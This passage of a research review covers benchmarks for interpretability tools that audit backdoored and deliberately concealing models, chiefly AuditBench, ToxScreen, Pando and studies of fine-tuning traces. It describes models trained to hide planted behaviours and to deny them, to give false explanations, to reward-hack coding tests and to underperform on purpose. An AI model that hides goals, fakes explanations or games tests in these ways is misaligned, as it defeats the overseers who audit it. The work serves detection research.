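| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40% | 3 |

Two entries named all four triggers, and both compared the backdoored network with a normal one. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that needs the name of a concept instead of example pictures. It measures how strongly each of a long list of concepts pushes the backdoored network towards a label such as "punching bag", and subtracts the same measurement for a normal ImageNet network. The concepts with the largest differences are the suspected triggers. Yun's team used differences between the two networks' predictions when generating and selecting images.

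The wrong guesses suggest why comparing with a normal network helps. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, guessed boxing gloves for the punching bag and a barrel for the drum. A normal network could easily make the same associations, so subtracting its response would probably have removed them. The evidence is tentative because there were only five entries, and two of them named three triggers each without using a normal network. But it supports the idea behind Denain and Steinhardt's reference models, and here one normal network was enough for the comparison.

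### Whether planted backdoors are too easy

Poisoned training data tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted backdoor may therefore be much easier to find than an accidental fault. In the 2024 report, they argue that the benchmark is still useful as a "basic sanity check", even if many real faults are unlike backdoors.

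Denain and Steinhardt similarly defend their own tests as easy ones that a useful tool should pass. But failing the 2023 benchmark is weaker evidence against a tool than this defense implies. The 2023 paper warns against reading too much into a failure, because the evidence comes from 12 backdoors and one multiple-choice survey. A tool that fails on textures may also still be good at finding objects.

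Stronger associations were not always easier to find. The elephant-skin backdoor worked on every test picture, but none of the nine methods helped people identify it. The chair backdoor worked on fewer than one picture in five, yet four of the five competition entries named it. The kind of trigger seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because a texture spread over a whole picture is harder to synthesize or recognize than an object, though the contestants were also specialists.

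### Usefulness or understanding

Casper's case for such benchmarks is based on a broader view that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps engineers find and fix faults. In the interview with Filan, Casper argued that powerful AI systems might arrive soon, leaving little time for research with only indirect benefits. Casper also thought that most interpretability work in AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, so more engineering would improve the balance. Practical tests would also show whether the field was making progress, whereas the value of an exploratory finding stays unclear until someone applies it.

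Filan argued for basic science on the grounds that if people are going to rely on neural networks for important work, it could be valuable to know what happens inside them. A general theory of deep learning might also predict what a training method will produce before there is a finished model to inspect. Casper agreed that engineers often benefit from theory but doubted that basic research alone would lead to rigorous and useful understanding. Deep learning has advanced mainly through experiment, and Casper saw no remarkable progress from basic interpretability research since about 2017.

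Casper also challenged reverse-engineering researchers to work out the rules used to label the training data of two small networks. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports solutions to both, and the one for the image network was confirmed. So detailed reverse-engineering can pass a test with a right answer. But these were toy networks, and the solvers knew there was a rule to find. Finding an unsuspected link between forks and cicadas in a full-sized image network is a much larger task.

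## Tests on language models trained to hide a behaviour

Since Hubinger's 2021 proposal, several groups have run auditing games on language models, where the auditor has to name a planted behaviour. People who looked for forks and smileys in image models chose from a list of eight options, but these auditors get no such list. A tool's score is its uplift, or how much more often auditors succeed with the tool than without it.

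Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the game on 56 language models in *AuditBench*. Like Denain and Steinhardt, they judge tools by whether the tools help reveal planted faults, but they do not cite the 2022 experiment, and nothing shows that their work grew out of it. They also summarize earlier games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden reward-hacking objective. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. People cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor.

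### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter the user in nearly every reply. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and still others give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and two from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess when asked, training one model in each pair more robustly than the other.

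The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with the suspect model, with or without one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Each tool gets 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

This scoring is generous because the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Since every model in the game has a planted behaviour, the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

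| Tool added to chat | What the investigator gets | Success | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% | |
| Automated text completion | The model's continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Automated user sampling | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Automated prefilling | Replies forced to begin with chosen words | 51.6% | +16.1 |
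| Petri | Reports from an automated auditor that runs preset scenarios | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | Replies produced while pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools are all black-box. In their automated form, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

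The test includes five white-box tools. Two of them use steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push its answers in some direction. One pushes towards honesty and the other towards the answers that prefilling tends to produce. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, each with a readable description. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to output.

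The five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, which learned from documents and had less robust training against confession. On models trained more robustly to conceal their behaviour, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points when the models had learned from documents and by 3.8 when they had learned from conversations.

These averages include honesty steering, which lowered scores by 11 points even on the easiest models. The other four tools raised scores on those models by about 11 points on average. Honesty steering may also account for much of the loss on the harder models. If so, the other white-box tools had little effect there.

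The figures come from a corrected version. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the training examples for the more robust models contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. Their March 2026 post, written before the correction, gives about 37% for chat alone, but the same two tools lead in both versions.

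### The model that disliked regulation

One planted behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator named the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The features active on 50 general prompts included some about AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

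Automated prefilling and automated text completion each reached 15 of 16 without using the model's internals. Activation oracles, which read the internals, reached 14, and the white-box method with the 44-point uplift did less well than that. A white-box tool should therefore be compared with the best black-box tool as well as with plain chat, much as attribution maps needed to be compared with an edge detector.

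No white-box tool helped with the models that praise Anthropic researchers. Using automated user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had less robust training against confession. When the model had to write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated users from different companies.

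### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They told a language model what the planted behaviour was and had it judge whether each tool's output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the investigator, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the investigator made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automation, it never tried the tool. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

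A tool can also distract. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri's reports it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. As a result it found a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. (Petri did help with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising the count from 17 to 41.)

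The hardest step may be forming the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong clue to someone who already knows about the cheating, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead.

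The researchers acknowledge that a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any test that only measures whether a tool's output contains a signal. The 2022 anomaly score is such a test, because it doesn't require an auditor to draw a conclusion from the pictures.

### Flagging a backdoor without finding it

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned language models but none reliably found the backdoors. This resembles the 2022 distinction between detection and localization. Searches for a backdoor tended to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a trigger.

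*ToxScreen* (2026), a very similar benchmark by Hughes, Xing and colleagues with about 800 backdoored models, shows how this happens. It assumes a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither training data nor a normal model for comparison. Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

A cruder method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it among the candidates. The method also suits only short triggers, because trying every pair of tokens would mean testing about 576 million candidates.

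A high rank can also be meaningless. One model was supposed to label harmful requests "unsafe", but 97% of random tokens made it answer "safe". Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself, so a defender could refuse to deploy it without learning the trigger.

### The traces of narrow training

The main objection to all these tests is that planted behaviours may be unnaturally easy to read. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, on a small set of texts about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and computed the average difference

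$$
\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big) ,
$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations in a middle layer at the $j$-th token of text $x$. They used only the first five tokens. When they added this difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text like its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, began something like a scientific baking manual.

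An AI agent with these readings and five exchanges with each model identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent limited to chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed this constant component, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. A tool might therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting a trace that a naturally acquired fault would not leave.

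They recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, their agents' descriptions no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, reports that mixing is not a dependable remedy. Its team used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, so that one would not be easier to audit simply because it showed the habit more.

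The results still varied widely with the training method. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to identify in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Models that acquired a habit by imitating another model's replies were much harder to read. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on it directly. Which training methods produced the easiest and hardest models to read also depended on the habit, the tool and the underlying model.

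This objection weakens AuditBench's positive results more than its negative ones. The white-box tools produced the largest gains on models trained on documents about the behaviour, and 20 of the 33 models in which Minder and colleagues found readable traces were of this type. If a tool fails even though the behaviour may be unusually easy to read, the objection gives no reason to expect the tool to do better on natural faults.

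### Planting a known rule

An auditor who succeeds with a white-box tool may have been able to get the same information just by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls both what a model says about itself and how many of its answers the auditor sees.

The test uses 720 small models fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, for example about whether to buy a car. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields. The auditor sees a model's decisions on ten random cases and must predict the model's decisions on 90 more. One language model proposes a rule from the evidence and another applies it.

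A short proof gives the most that a tool can add. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees the ten cases and the model's explanation, and $a_1$ the accuracy of the best one that also sees the tool's output. Then

$$
a_1 - a_0 \le \sqrt{I/2} .
$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new case, given the ten cases, the explanation and the new case itself. If the output adds none, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot help an ideal auditor.

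| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

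Reading the explanation works better than every white-box tool when the explanation is true, but only the gradient methods help when it is missing or false. These methods belong to the same family as the attribution maps in the 2022 experiment. Relevance patching, a refined version, estimates how much each field contributed to the decision. Circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of a model's computation, gave no reliable benefit.

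To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed what determined the score each tool gave to a field in tests on 80 of the models. Whether the field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so they reflected what the model was reading more than what it used to decide.

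The gains are modest, however. A simple program that takes a vote among decision rules consistent with the ten cases, without looking inside the model, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. With false explanations, it scored almost the same as relevance patching. But the program relies on being given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model would not know. *Pando* also does not answer the objection about narrow training, because its models are narrowly fine-tuned too.

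### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection by using behaviours that models already have. It establishes the right answer by experiment instead of by planting a fault. An AI agent searches a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for something unexpected, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

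In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that produces random numbers. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

In the test, a predictor (another AI model) sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates how likely the edit is to change the behaviour substantially. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. A tool has uplift if the predictor does better with it than with the conversation alone.

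Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which produce a written description of an activation, were tested, and none succeeded. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the results differ from those of auditing games. In a narrowly fine-tuned model, an auditor can look for active concepts that don't appear in the prompt. The parameter names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so it isn't unusual for them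 to be among the active concepts.

Anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer to this test without a tool, so the test is a proxy for harder questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognized a test. The predictor could read the model's internals but not change them, which excludes steering, because changing them would come close to running the prompt experiment. Since all three tools describe activations, the study does not show whether the gradient methods that helped in *Pando* would help with natural behaviours.

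Supporters of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, but here the predictor starts with the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, Anthropic's model Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a test of hypothesis-finding also needs a baseline without the tool.
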